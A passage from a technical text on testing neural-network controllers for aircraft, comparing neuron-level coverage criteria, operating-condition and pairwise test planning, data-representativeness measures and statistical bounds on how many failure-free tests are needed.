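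DeepXplore found thousands of errors across 15 networks, and on average it took less than a second on a laptop to find one. Its inputs reached 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs. But its search objective rewards disagreement between networks as well as coverage, so the number of errors alone does not show how much the coverage term contributed.

### Dividing up each neuron's output

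Neuron coverage treats an output of 0.1 and an output of 1 alike. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, proposed finer measures. They first run the training data through the network and record the lowest and highest output of each neuron. For k-multisection coverage, they divide the range between the two into k equal sections and count the sections that the tests reach:

KMNC(T, k) = (sections reached, summed over all neurons) / (k · |N|)

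Boundary coverage concerns outputs outside the recorded range. If U is the set of neurons that some test drives above their highest recorded output, and L is the set that some test drives below their lowest, then

NBC(T) = (|U| + |L|) / (2 · |N|)

Strong neuron activation coverage is a variant that uses only the upper side, |U| / |N|. Top-k coverage is the share of neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer for at least one test. Ma and colleagues also count top-k patterns, the different combinations of most active neurons that the tests produce.

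Suppose the three-neuron controller's training data filled the whole range from 0 to 1, so that each neuron's recorded range is also 0 to 1. With k = 20, the two tests that gave full neuron coverage reach only 5 of the 60 sections, or about 8%. Full coverage takes at least 39 tests, because h1 and h2 are never active together and need separate tests. At least one test must also push h3 above 0.95. In the faulty version, every input that does so gives a command of more than 1.09, so full coverage under the finer criterion is certain to expose the fault.

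That depends on k. With k = 2, the tests (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.9) and (0.8, 0.8) reach all six sections, and the faulty controller passes all three. Even a large k would not guarantee that the tests find a fault that appears only at a particular combination of h1 and h3, because the criterion scores each neuron separately.

The input (2, 0) would raise the boundary coverage score because it drives h1 to twice its recorded maximum, but it lies outside the controller's range, and no input within that range can raise the score. A ReLU neuron's output also cannot go below zero, so half the targets are unreachable and the score cannot exceed 50%. Top-1 coverage adds nothing in this example, since each neuron is the most active in one of the first three tests.

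After the initial run over the training data, most of these measures take little more computation than neuron coverage. Ma and colleagues did not provide a way to generate tests for the measures. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that Ma and colleagues used existing attack methods to produce inputs that raised the scores. Later researchers have often used fuzzing, in which a program repeatedly makes random changes to an input and keeps the versions that increase coverage.

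### Criteria modelled on MC/DC

The measures so far don't account for the connections between layers. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) adapts MC/DC, the aviation criterion for decisions in code, to include them. It treats a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. Covering a pair of connected neurons takes two tests that show the first neuron affecting the second. For large networks, the paper uses groups of neurons instead of single neurons.

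A neuron changes sign if the sum entering its ReLU is negative in only one of the two tests. It changes value if its output changes by an amount the tester considers significant, such as doubling. Combining the two kinds of change gives four criteria.

| Criterion | Earlier layer | Neuron in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | The condition neuron changes sign and the others do not | Changes sign |
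| Value-sign | The condition neuron changes value and no neuron changes sign | Changes sign |
| Sign-value | The condition neuron changes sign and the others do not | Changes value but not sign |
| Value-value | The condition neuron changes value and no neuron changes sign | Changes value but not sign |

The score is the number of pairs covered divided by the number of pairs in the network.

In the original three-neuron controller, the tests (0.3, 0.4) and (0.9, 1) give sign-sign coverage of the pair h3 and u. From the first test to the second, h3 switches on, h1 stays off, h2 stays on, and the command u goes from −0.1 to 0.35. In the second test, the aircraft is already pitching up faster than the pilot asked, but the controller still gives a nose-up command. This may be correct, because holding a high pitch rate can require a steady deflection of the tail, or it may be a serious fault.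 The command meets the requirement |u| ≤ 1 in either case, so although the coverage criterion led the tester to this case, someone still has to decide what the correct command is.

No two tests can do the same for h1 or h2. The sums entering these neurons are exact opposites, so when one switches on, the other switches off. Sign-sign coverage of this controller can't exceed one third, excluding inputs where x1 equals x2.

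These criteria take more computation because the number of pairs grows with the product of the layer sizes. Two adjacent layers of 100 neurons have 10,000 pairs. Sun and colleagues got similar results when they kept only the pairs with the ten largest weights into each neuron. To generate tests, they start from a known input and fix which neurons are active. This reduces the network to a set of linear equations, and a standard solver can search for the nearest input that makes the required change. Each solver call took between 0.5 and 0.94 seconds on networks with a few hundred neurons. For larger networks, they used a gradient search, which is faster but can fail to find a suitable pair of inputs even when one exists.

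Sun and colleagues prove that full sign-sign coverage implies full neuron coverage. They also discuss safety coverage, a stricter criterion that requires a test for every combination of active and inactive neurons. The three-neuron controller has four such combinations within its range, again ignoring ties. Adding (0.4, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.4) to the two earlier tests covers all four, but the controller with the faulty weight still passes. The command is a linear function of the inputs within each combination, and one test in the middle is little guide to the command's largest value there.

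### Surprise and spread

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, compare the neuron outputs that each test produces, called its activation trace, with the traces of the training data. They call the difference surprise, and argue that a good test should be somewhat surprising, but not too surprising. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) describes two ways to measure surprise. One estimates how likely the test's trace is, given the training traces, and the other measures its distance from them. A later version uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a trace is from the average training trace, adjusted for how neuron outputs normally vary together.

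To turn surprise into coverage, the tester chooses a maximum value U and divides the range from 0 to U into m equal buckets:

SC(T) = (buckets containing at least one test) / m

A test generator can then look for inputs that fall into empty buckets. In the three-neuron controller, the input (2, 0) has the trace (2, 0, 1). The nearest trace from inside the normal range is (1, 0, 0), at a distance of √2 (about 1.41). If the training data are dense, every input inside the range has a distance close to zero, including (1, 1), where the faulty version breaks its limit.

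Surprise can be slow to compute because the first two measures compare each test with every item of training data. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, needed over 12 hours to compute the distance measure for one set of tests from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, while the faster criteria took a few minutes. The Mahalanobis version avoids those comparisons but stores a large matrix for each class, which made it impractical for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

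Two other criteria compare whole traces. Cluster coverage counts the groups that the traces form. In neuron path coverage, the neurons in each layer that contributed most to the output form a path through the network, and the criterion counts how many different kinds of path the tests produce. It requires access to the network's weights and gradients.

Yuan and colleagues object that all these criteria cut continuous outputs into arbitrary pieces, and that the results depend heavily on where the cuts fall. Their alternative, NeuraL Coverage (NLC), measures how widely the outputs in each layer spread and how they vary together:

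NLC(T) = Σ_l (1 / m_l²) · Σ_i Σ_j |cov(n_i, n_j)|

Here m_l is the number of neurons in layer l, and cov(n_i, n_j) is the covariance of two neurons' outputs over the tests, which is the variance when i = j. NLC has no thresholds to choose, and the tester can update the score for a new test without going back to earlier ones. A fuzzer guided by NLC keeps inputs that increase the spread.

For the hidden layer of the three-neuron controller, the tests (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) give an NLC of 0.148. Adding (2, 0) raises it to 0.222. Adding (0.5, 0.5) instead, a test that activates no neuron, lowers it to 0.104. It is awkward for a coverage score to fall as tests are added, so Yuan and colleagues ignore any test that would lower it.

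*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that this fix makes the score depend on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times for each of several image classifiers, and the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest. The network's last layer also accounted for more than 89% of the total, although NLC is supposed to reflect every layer. Since NLC has no maximum, a tester can't use it to decide when to stop. Kim and colleagues conclude that NLC does not qualify as a coverage criterion.

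### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Much of the early evidence for these criteria came from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a network gets them wrong. Ma and colleagues added 10,000 adversarial versions to 10,000 test images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. For LeNet-4, a network of 148 neurons, adding the images from one kind of attack raised 10,000-section coverage from 39.7% to 52.3% and boundary coverage from 9.1% to 16.2%. They inferred that higher coverage could improve the chance of finding defects.

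The comparison has a weakness, because adding the adversarial images doubled the test set, and ten thousand more ordinary images might also have raised the scores. Another result from the same study shows how closely a score can follow the number of tests. On VGG-19, a much larger network, 5,000 ordinary photographs produced 4,999 different top-1 patterns, so counting patterns was almost the same as counting photographs.

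Yuan and colleagues tested the effect of test-set size with CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They compared the 10,000 real test images with two artificial sets made by adding random noise to only 100 of them. The scores below show how much each set increased coverage of a ResNet-50 network beyond what the training data achieved.

| Measure | 10,000 real images | 10,000 noisy copies of 100 images | 100,000 noisy copies of 100 images |
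|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage (threshold 0.75) | 2.15% | 2.52% | 4.54% |
| 100-section coverage | 8.52% | 26.96% | 28.37% |
| Top-1 patterns | 9,995 | 9,586 | 80,561 |
| NLC | 1.03 | 0.05 | 0.47 |

The 100,000 noisy copies score highest on every measure except NLC. Yuan and colleagues conclude that scores on the older criteria depend more on the number of tests than on their variety. The 100-section scores suggest that noise also raises the score, since noisy copies scored about three times as high as the same number of real images.

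Kim and colleagues dispute the assumption that the real images are more diverse. They argue that a network may respond differently to images that look alike to a person, and they found that 100 randomly chosen images preserved most of the variety in the network's neuron outputs. This is a fair objection to using Yuan and colleagues' ranking as a universal standard, but their ranking seems more useful for testing a controller. A hundred flight conditions with added sensor noise are a poor substitute for 10,000 different conditions, even if the neurons respond in many different ways.

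*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) compared 14 measures, counting different settings of the same criterion separately, and kept the test set the same size to remove the effect of size. Replacing up to 10% of 1,000 MNIST images with adversarial ones raised ten of the measures. Another experiment used a network with a backdoor, a hidden fault planted through the training data that made it classify any digit with a white square in the corner as a 7. Replacing up to 10% of the images with ones containing the square raised only five measures and lowered four. No version of neuron coverage or of the MC/DC-style criteria revealed the change.

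Even the successes in these two experiments have limited value, because a tester with the correct labels would have noticed the problem from the network's accuracy, which fell from about 98% to 89% or 90% as the bad images were added. Coverage was more informative in a third experiment, which used sets of 800 images containing between one and ten different digits. Accuracy stayed between about 96% and 97.5%, but 11 of the 14 measures were highest for the set with all ten digits. The exceptions included neuron coverage with a threshold of zero, which was already 100% with a single digit.

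Sign-sign coverage was 0% in all of those 800-image sets, but Sun and colleagues had reached between 86.7% and 100% on ten other MNIST networks. They had generated tests to meet the criterion, while Usman and colleagues used existing images and grouped the neurons. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, between 5.8% and 18.9% of the sign-sign test pairs were adversarial examples. But their solver looks for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that will cover a pair, and adversarial examples occur among such small changes. To isolate the criterion's contribution, one would need to compare these tests with equally small changes chosen without it.

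Treating adversarial examples as faults creates another problem, because coverage may rise when an image is altered even if the network still classifies it correctly. Yuan and colleagues tested this by altering 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in the style of an attack without changing how the network classified them. With one attack method, these harmless alterations raised ResNet-50's boundary coverage by 3.33%, while 10,000 unaltered images had not raised it at all. A much larger set of successful attacks raised it by 3.94%. With a second attack method, the harmless alterations had no effect on boundary coverage.

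Other kinds of fault are a better test of coverage criteria. Kim and colleagues used a tool that imitates developers' mistakes to create 101 faulty networks for CIFAR-10. The original test images exposed 44 of them, and images with harmless adversarial alterations exposed 46. The difference is small, but it counts against Yuan and colleagues' assumption that the altered images must be weaker tests. Kim and colleagues recommend judging criteria by real or planted faults of many kinds, and comparing each test set with a larger one that contains it. They note that researchers still lack a comprehensive collection of real faults.

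Raising coverage can also make tests less realistic. According to Kim and colleagues, Harel-Canada and colleagues found in 2020 that increasing neuron coverage could produce less natural inputs and coincide with worse fault detection. Kim and colleagues also cite studies in which higher coverage did not always mean a better network, and in which coverage-guided testing was often less effective than adversarial attacks. For an aircraft controller, an unnatural input might combine a high altitude with an airspeed too low to sustain flight. A strange command in response to that input would matter only if a failed sensor reported those values.

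### What the scores are still useful for

Kim and colleagues reject NLC but defend the idea of coverage. They point out that coverage differs from the ability to reveal faults, so the two need not rise together. A test set made up entirely of extreme cases may find many faults, but it should have low coverage because it leaves normal operation untested. But this distinction also weakens the case for accepting a high coverage score as safety evidence, since an assessor mainly wants to know whether faults remain.

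Coverage may be more useful for guiding a search for inputs worth trying than for deciding when testing is complete, since the score can change with the order of the tests. Yuan and colleagues ran a fuzzer from 1,000 starting images for up to 10,000 rounds or six hours. With NLC as the guide, it found errors at a higher rate than with random changes or any of the older criteria they tried. Kim and colleagues, who criticise much of the paper, consider this experiment properly designed.

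Another proposed use of coverage is ranking tests. If an expert must work out the right answer for each test, it helps to start with those most likely to reveal a fault. Most coverage criteria are poorly suited to this. *DeepGini* (2019) explains that a single test normally falls into one section of each neuron's range, so almost every test has the same k-multisection score. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) also reports that ranking tests by coverage is neither effective nor efficient, though it proposes a rival method.

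Surprise is better suited to ranking inputs because each input has its own value. It can also help detect unusual inputs, including adversarial ones. In Yuan and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50, ordinary images reached 146 new buckets of distance-based surprise, and successful attacks by one method reached 785. Harmless alterations by the same method reached 463, with a tenth as many images as the ordinary set. Surprise therefore indicates that an input is unlike the training data, whether or not the network handles it correctly. This makes it less useful for counting faults, but an operator may want an alarm that responds to any unfamiliar input.

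Coverage can also help developers find neurons that no test activates. DNNCov, a tool by Usman and colleagues, shows how many tests activate each neuron. If the count is zero, the tests may have missed something or the network may not need that neuron. A developer can investigate both possibilities without assuming that a high overall score means the network is safe.

### Controllers and changing weights

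Almost all of these experiments used classifiers, most of them for images. Pei and colleagues came closer to control by testing three networks that choose a steering angle from a camera image. One network correctly steered left on one image but steered right, towards a guard rail, on a slightly darker version. Usman and colleagues included TinyTaxiNet, which estimates an aircraft's position and heading relative to the centre line of a runway from a small image. Its 7,386 standard tests activated 67.65% of the neurons. But they only measured the coverage of those tests, and used handwritten digits for their experiments on variety and faults.

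Neither study fed the network's outputs back into a moving vehicle, so the results may not carry over to a closed loop, where small errors can build up. The size of the test set is also a bigger problem in a closed loop. At the second F-15 design's 80 updates a second, a one-minute simulation gives a network 4,800 inputs, most almost identical to the one before. Neuron coverage could reach its maximum in the first few seconds and then provide no information about the rest of the flight. FalsifAI, which does use coverage to search a closed loop, is discussed with the other methods for finding failures there.

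If the controller keeps learning, its coverage score may describe an earlier version of the network. When the last weight of the three-neuron controller moves from 0.5 to 1.2, the outputs of h1, h2 and h3 for any given input stay the same. Their neuron, multisection, boundary and top-k coverage and their surprise and NLC scores therefore stay the same too, even though the controller can now break its limit. If learning instead changes h3 to ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2), this neuron can never become active within the normal range, and neuron coverage falls from 100% to 67%. The controller still meets its requirement, because the command is now x1 − x2.

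The second F-15 design resembles the first of these cases, because learning changed only the weights that its Sigma-Pi networks applied to their products of inputs. For a fixed set of test inputs, any coverage measured on the products would have stayed the same however the weights changed during a flight. The first design's Dynamic Cell Structure could add points as it learned. If each point counts as a neuron, each new point lowers the coverage score until a test reaches it.

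## Choosing tests from the operating conditions, and how many are needed

Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl warn in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* that even small changes to a network's weights can invalidate an earlier analysis of neuron coverage. Coverage of the operating conditions avoids this problem, because a tester can list those conditions without looking inside the network.

### From an ODD to a test plan

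The tester starts by listing the parameters that define the ODD and choosing a few values for each. The hypothetical plan below is for a pitch controller on an aircraft like the F-15. The last four rows add disturbances and failures, which a description of normal flight would leave out.

| Parameter | Values to test |
|---|---|
| Altitude | 5,000, 20,000, 35,000 or 50,000 feet |
| Speed | Mach 0.2, 0.6, 1.1 or 1.6 |
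| Fuel | 10%, 40%, 70% or 100% |
| Centre of gravity | Four positions between the forward and rear limits |
| Bank angle | 0, 20, 40 or 60 degrees |
| Pitch rate requested | −5, 2, 5 or 10 degrees per second |
| Turbulence | None, light, moderate or severe |
| Gyroscope | Normal, noisy, biased or frozen |
| Right tail surface | Normal, or jammed at 0, 2 or 4 degrees |
| Delay in carrying out commands | 0, 1, 2 or 4 control cycles |

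Some combinations are impossible, so the tester marks them and leaves them out. For example, the aircraft cannot sustain flight at Mach 0.2 and 50,000 feet.

Each test also needs a pass criterion taken from a requirement. The limit |u| ≤ 1 applies to every test, but other criteria depend on the conditions. An undamaged aircraft might have to reach the requested pitch rate within two seconds, while one with a jammed tail might only have to stay controllable. With a frozen gyroscope, the controller may have to switch itself off to pass. If testers record which requirement each test checks, they can find requirements that no test covers.

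Some requirements for a network apply only to many tests taken together. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) describes a network for which engineers cannot specify the right output for each input, so they specify statistical expectations instead. They can still write an ordinary requirement that the software output "validity = True" when its inputs are inside the operational design domain (ODD) and "False" otherwise.

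The list of parameters may be incomplete. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures that de Gelder and colleagues proposed for automated vehicles: the share of the ODD that recorded driving covers, and the share of recorded driving that fits the tester's catalogue of scenarios. The second measure can reveal missing parameters. For example, the plan above has no row for ice on the wings, so tests could cover the whole plan without including ice. Flight records, however, would contain icing that fits none of the plan's rows.

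### A worked example from collision avoidance

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* applies most of these steps to VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its five inputs are the altitude difference, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the time until the aircraft are closest, and the previous advice. Dividing their ranges into bins gives 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 combinations. The researchers reduced this to 192,000 by keeping the other aircraft in level flight and ignoring the previous advice.

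The researchers then used physical limits to remove more combinations. The pilot's own aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second, and a near-collision means coming within 100 feet vertically. With ten seconds left, two aircraft more than about 633 feet apart in altitude cannot get that close. Removing such cases, and those in which the aircraft are already moving apart, left 76,416 combinations. The researchers had 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations, but these covered only 2,001 of the combinations, or 2.62%. The method also lists the missing combinations, which testers can turn into new scenarios.

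The paper claims that these reductions discard no combination that matters for safety, but this is doubtful for aircraft that are moving apart. Bad advice, which the tests are meant to find, could turn one of them back towards the other. Most of the reduction came from fixing two inputs, so even full coverage would not show how the system responds to a climbing aircraft. The paper calls coverage necessary but not sufficient, because a single data point covers a bin whether or not the system responded correctly.

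The size of the bins matters too. Suppose a tester divides each input of the three-neuron controller into four equal bins and tests the centre of each of the 16 combinations. The faulty version, whose last weight is 1.2, passes every test because its largest command in these tests is 0.9, at (0.875, 0.875). With ten bins per input, the test at (0.95, 0.95) gives a command of 1.08 and exposes the fault. Four bins would also have been enough if the tester had tested the ends of each range as well as the centres.

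### Covering pairs of values

The F-15 plan has ten parameters with four values each, which makes 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. At one minute per simulation, running them all would take about two years. Pairwise testing needs fewer simulations because it only requires every value of each parameter to occur at least once with every value of each other parameter.

Ten parameters with four values each form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs of parameters, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, so the tests must cover 720 pairs of values. One test covers 45 of them, so covering them all takes at least 720 / 45 = 16 tests. A set of tests that covers every pair of values is called a covering array.

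Sixteen tests can be enough for five parameters, but not for ten. They could cover all 720 pairs only if no pair occurred twice, so no two tests could share more than one value. But each of a test's ten values would also have to occur in three other tests. That makes 30 matches spread over only 15 other tests, so at least one of them would share two or more values with the first test, repeating a pair.

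Twenty-eight tests are enough. The tester takes a 16-test array for the first five parameters and copies its columns for the other five. The only pairs missing are those in which a parameter and its copy have different values. Twelve more tests cover these, one for each ordered pair of different values. In each test, the first five parameters all take the first value and the last five all take the second. The US standards agency NIST notes that the smallest size of a covering array is generally unknown, so testers usually rely on software to find a reasonably small one.

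Marking Mach 0.2 at 50,000 feet as impossible removes 65,536 full combinations but only one of the 720 pairs. The test-generation software still needs this constraint. Without it, the software could put that pair into a test that can't be run, and the other 44 pairs in the test might go untested. A similar problem arises if a frozen gyroscope makes the controller switch off immediately, because the test's other nine settings then never affect the network.

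### What pairwise coverage misses

A fault may need three conditions at once, such as low speed, a jammed tail and a noisy gyroscope. The plan's parameters form 120 groups of three, with 7,680 combinations of values in total. Each test covers one combination from each group, so 28 tests cover at most 28 × 120 = 3,360 combinations, which is less than half.

NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that most software failures depend on one or two parameters and that nearly all depend on six or fewer. Pairwise testing could find a fault that appears only when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2, to use one of its examples. To catch failures that depend on more than two parameters, NIST recommends covering all combinations of four to six parameters. For the plan above, this takes at least 256 tests for groups of four and 4,096 for groups of six.

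The evidence for this rule is limited. An earlier NIST summary cites six studies and calls the data "certainly not conclusive". In those studies, the largest number of interacting parameters was between four and six. The study of an aircraft collision-avoidance program used errors that researchers had planted.

*TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep-learning systems, also describes the rule as an assumption of combinatorial testing. The rule is more doubtful for neural networks because a neuron adds up contributions from all its inputs, whereas ordinary code often fails when a few specific conditions in an "if" statement are true. Suppose a neuron adds ten inputs, each set to 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and causes a fault when the total exceeds 9.8. Only one of the 1,048,576 combinations triggers the fault, the one with every input at 1, and tests that cover every combination of values for each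 group of six inputs could still miss it.

How the tester defines the parameters also affects what the tests cover. *M³-Test* (2026) makes this point about software that answers questions about images. In the F-15 plan, the tester could merge altitude and speed into one parameter with 16 values. Pairwise coverage would then take at least 64 tests, but those tests would pair every combination of altitude and speed with every value of each remaining parameter. The extra tests make sense for conditions that engineers expect to interact.

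### Covering a learned map of the inputs

Such a list is hard to write for a camera image, which may contain thousands of pixels. In *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, Byun and Rayadurgam (2020) proposed learning the parameters from data. They used a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The first, the encoder, compresses each image into a few numbers, and the second rebuilds the image from them. Similar images get similar numbers, so the numbers act as coordinates on a map of the inputs, called a manifold.

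Manifold coverage divides each of the d coordinates into k sections that are equally likely to contain a training image. The score is the share of the resulting combinations that the tests reach:

MCC(T) = (combinations containing at least one test) / k^d

With eight coordinates and three sections each, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations. In an experiment with handwritten digits, images of a single digit covered between 14.1% and 29.9% of the combinations, and images of all ten digits covered 83.6%. Neuron coverage was about 73% in every case, so it could not be used to distinguish a set of only sevens from a set of all ten digits. Byun and Rayadurgam also measured how closely each criterion's targets were associated with particular digits, on a scale from 0 to 1. Manifold coverage scored 0.83, neuron boundary coverage 0.42 and neuron coverage 0.13.

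These results show that the map reflects what is in the images, but not that covering the map finds more errors. Byun and colleagues later tested whether it does, using nine networks: three for digits, three for the CIFAR-10 photographs and three that choose a steering angle from a dashboard-camera image. They went through a large pool of images in random order and kept each image that raised a given coverage score, up to 10,000 images. They then rated each selection by how many errors it exposed.

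Manifold coverage did worse than random selection on digits, scoring about 0.07 against 0.11. On two of the three photograph networks, it scored almost the same as random selection. On steering, it scored between 0.31 and 0.65, compared with 0.16 to 0.17 for random selection, and beat the neuron-based measures in almost every comparison. The steering images were taken in different circumstances from the training data, and Byun and colleagues think this favoured criteria that select unfamiliar inputs. Distance-based surprise, which they did not apply to steering, was the best criterion on digits.

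Selecting the images on which the network was least certain exposed more errors than any coverage criterion did, and combining uncertainty with a criterion exposed fewer errors than uncertainty alone. But a tester who wants to estimate how often a controller fails also needs a balanced test set, and selecting uncertain images usually made the digit and photograph sets less balanced. Manifold coverage improved the balance of the steering tests from about 0.64 to about 0.8, where 1 means that steering angles occur in the same proportions as in the training data.

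Input Distribution Coverage, a related criterion by Dola and colleagues that *TEASMA* (2023) describes, applies combinatorial coverage to a map learned by an autoencoder. Kim and colleagues report that it correlates strongly with fault detection. However, *TEASMA* notes that such a map works only for inputs like those the autoencoder learned from, so an autoencoder trained on clear days gives no reliable coordinates for fog.

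That limitation can also give testers a way to reject unrealistic images. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) compared valid and invalid tests from three test generators on eight networks, using four neuron-based criteria. In 72% of the comparisons, the invalid tests achieved at least as much coverage as the valid ones, so testers cannot use those coverage scores to filter out invalid tests.

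### Measuring how different the tests are

Another approach needs no sections or bins. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, describe each test image by a row of numbers, or features, and calculate

G(S) = det(V · Vᵀ)

where V contains one row for each test in the set S. For two tests, G is the square of the area of the parallelogram between their rows, so similar tests give a small value. For the three-neuron controller, using the two inputs directly as features, the tests (1, 0) and (0, 1) give G = 1. The tests (0.6, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.6), which achieved full neuron coverage, give only 0.0121.

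Aghababaeyan and colleagues obtained the features from a separate network that others had trained on millions of photographs, so they never had to run the network under test. To avoid counting the same fault repeatedly, they grouped similar errors and counted each group as one fault. In experiments with five networks and four datasets, test sets with higher geometric diversity tended to reveal more faults, while the neuron-based criteria correlated with neither faults nor diversity.

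This is better evidence than a count of adversarial examples because the tests were natural images, but the grouping is itself an estimate. G is also always zero when there are more tests than features, which limits its use for controllers with few inputs. The three-neuron controller has two inputs, so any set of three tests scores zero. Testers would need more features, perhaps taken from the aircraft's whole path during each simulation.

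### Whether the tests resemble real use

Tests can cover every bin and still contain conditions in the wrong proportions. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) examine this in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, using 1.97 million rows of simulated data for VerticalCAS and a similar system that gives horizontal advice. For each input, they choose a target distribution, preferably from real flights, and compare the simulated data with it.

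They began with the chi-squared test, one of the methods EASA suggests. It compares O_i, the number of data points in bin i, with the expected number E_i:

χ² = Σ (O_i − E_i)² / E_i

The trouble is that a mismatch of a given size makes χ² grow in proportion to the number of data points, n. One small mismatch might give χ² = 1 with 10,000 points and 200 with two million. With 100 bins, the test rejects the data above about 123, so it would accept the smaller dataset and reject the larger one. Stefani and colleagues therefore used Cramér's V, which they define as √(χ²/n), and the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

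D = Σ P_i · log(P_i / Q_i)

P_i is the target share of the data in bin i, and Q_i is the actual share. D is zero for a perfect match and rises steeply when data are missing from bins that should contain them under the target.

For VerticalCAS, the altitude differences filled about 90% of the bins, but most were within 500 feet of zero, while the target distribution was much broader. The divergence was 1.04, far above the 0.5 that Stefani and colleagues treat as a failure, but V was 0.168, which they rate as good. They attribute the disagreement to the divergence's sensitivity to empty bins.

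However, the values of V look too small for the formula. For the time to closest approach, V was 0.0013, which with 1.97 million rows implies a χ² of no more than about 4, yet Stefani and colleagues report that the chi-squared test rejected this input. If their software also divided χ² by the number of bins minus one, as some versions of V do, the altitude score under the stated formula would be about 1.67, and altitude would fail on both measures.

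The result also depends on the target, which this study based on expert judgement. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that the altitude score was poor partly because the target was too broad, as real encounters tend to involve small altitude differences. They plan to use operational data later.

EASA commissioned a wider study of such methods from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. The MLEAP Consortium's *MLEAP Final report* (2024) identifies more than 15 factors that affect whether data are complete and representative. None of the tools the consortium tested could isolate even a subset of these factors, and all needed careful interpretation by experts. A fundamental difficulty is that judging objectively whether data are complete or representative requires knowing the full range and true distribution of the conditions. The consortium also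 notes that developers must include extra examples of rare cases for the network to learn them, which makes the data less representative. It recommends a process for networks trained offline and suggests that others could extend it to online learning.

### How many tests without a failure are enough

If the tests do represent real use, statistics can turn a run of passes into a limit on the probability of failure. Suppose a controller fails on a fraction p of flights. The chance that it passes n independent test flights is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, the tester needs this chance to be no more than 5%:

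(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001, this gives 2,995 flights. When p is small, the answer is close to 3/p, so for p = 10⁻⁹ it is about three billion flights.

A common target for airliner systems is at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Testing one aircraft for three billion hours would take about 340,000 years. A thousand simulators running 100 times faster than real time could cover those hours in about three and a half years, but the result would be valid only if the simulators were accurate. Even a one-in-a-million chance that they miss a dangerous fault would be far larger than the probability the tests were meant to establish.

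The 95% means that a controller with a failure probability of p or more would pass all the tests at most 5% of the time, not that the controller has a 95% chance of being safe. Developers can easily undermine this guarantee by training and testing more controllers until one passes. If they train ten controllers that each fail once in 1,000 flights, and give each one 2,995 new tests, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes them all.

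The tests must also be independent. The second F-15 design would process 2,995 sets of readings in 37 seconds, but these would count as only one test flight. A tester also cannot count the 28 pairwise tests towards the 2,995, because they are chosen deliberately rather than drawn at random from expected use.

Random flights are a poor way to check rare conditions. If a tail surface jams on one flight in 10,000, 2,995 random flights have only a 26% chance of including a jam. The controller could fail every time the surface jams and still meet the limit of one failure in 1,000 flights. Testers therefore need to test rare conditions deliberately as well as run random flights, and should report the two sets of results separately or weight them by how often each condition occurs.

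If the sampling is wrong, running more tests may not help. With a last weight of 1.2, the three-neuron controller breaks its limit when x1 + x2/11 > 1. If x1 and x2 are equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, this happens on one input in 22, and 65 random tests are enough for a 95% chance of finding the fault. If the simulator never produces an x1 above 0.9, no number of tests will find the fault.

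A weak oracle has similar effects. If it detects half of all failures, at random, the tester needs 5,990 passes instead of 2,995. If it always misses the same kind of failure, more tests will not reveal that kind. The F-15's square-nozzle database was an oracle of the second type.

### After a weight update

The calculation also assumes that the controller stays the same. Suppose the original three-neuron controller passes tests on 2,995 random pairs of inputs, and then learning changes its last weight to 1.2. Those tests support a failure probability below 0.001 for the original controller, but the new one fails with probability 1/22, or about 0.045. If the new controller passes a test, that pass can't be added to the earlier 2,995 because they came from a different controller.

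A tester could reasonably rerun the same inputs with the new weights if nobody used those tests to choose the weights. If the learning rule or the developers adjusted the weights until the tests passed, the results no longer show how the controller performs on new inputs. Rerunning the tests is also impractical if the weights change many times a second.

Testers can instead treat a whole flight, including the learning, as a single test. If every flight starts with the same weights, 2,995 successful flights support a claim about the learning rule together with those starting weights. But if the aircraft keeps what it has learned, its second flight starts from weights that the tests may never have included.

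Some earlier test results can also remain valid after a small update. Changing the last weight from 0.5 to 0.6 changes the three-neuron controller's command by at most 0.1, because h3 is never more than 1 within the normal range. Every test in which |u| was 0.9 or less would therefore still pass. This works for single inputs, but in a closed loop the aircraft may after a few seconds be in a state that the earlier test never reached.

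## Searching the closed loop for failures

A test of a single input cannot show whether a wrong command matters, because that depends on what the aircraft does over the next few cycles. *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran and Xiang, 2020) notes that requirements usually concern the outputs for a network on its own and the state of the plant for a closed loop. That state depends on the plant's physics as well as on the network.

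### Errors that fade and errors that add up
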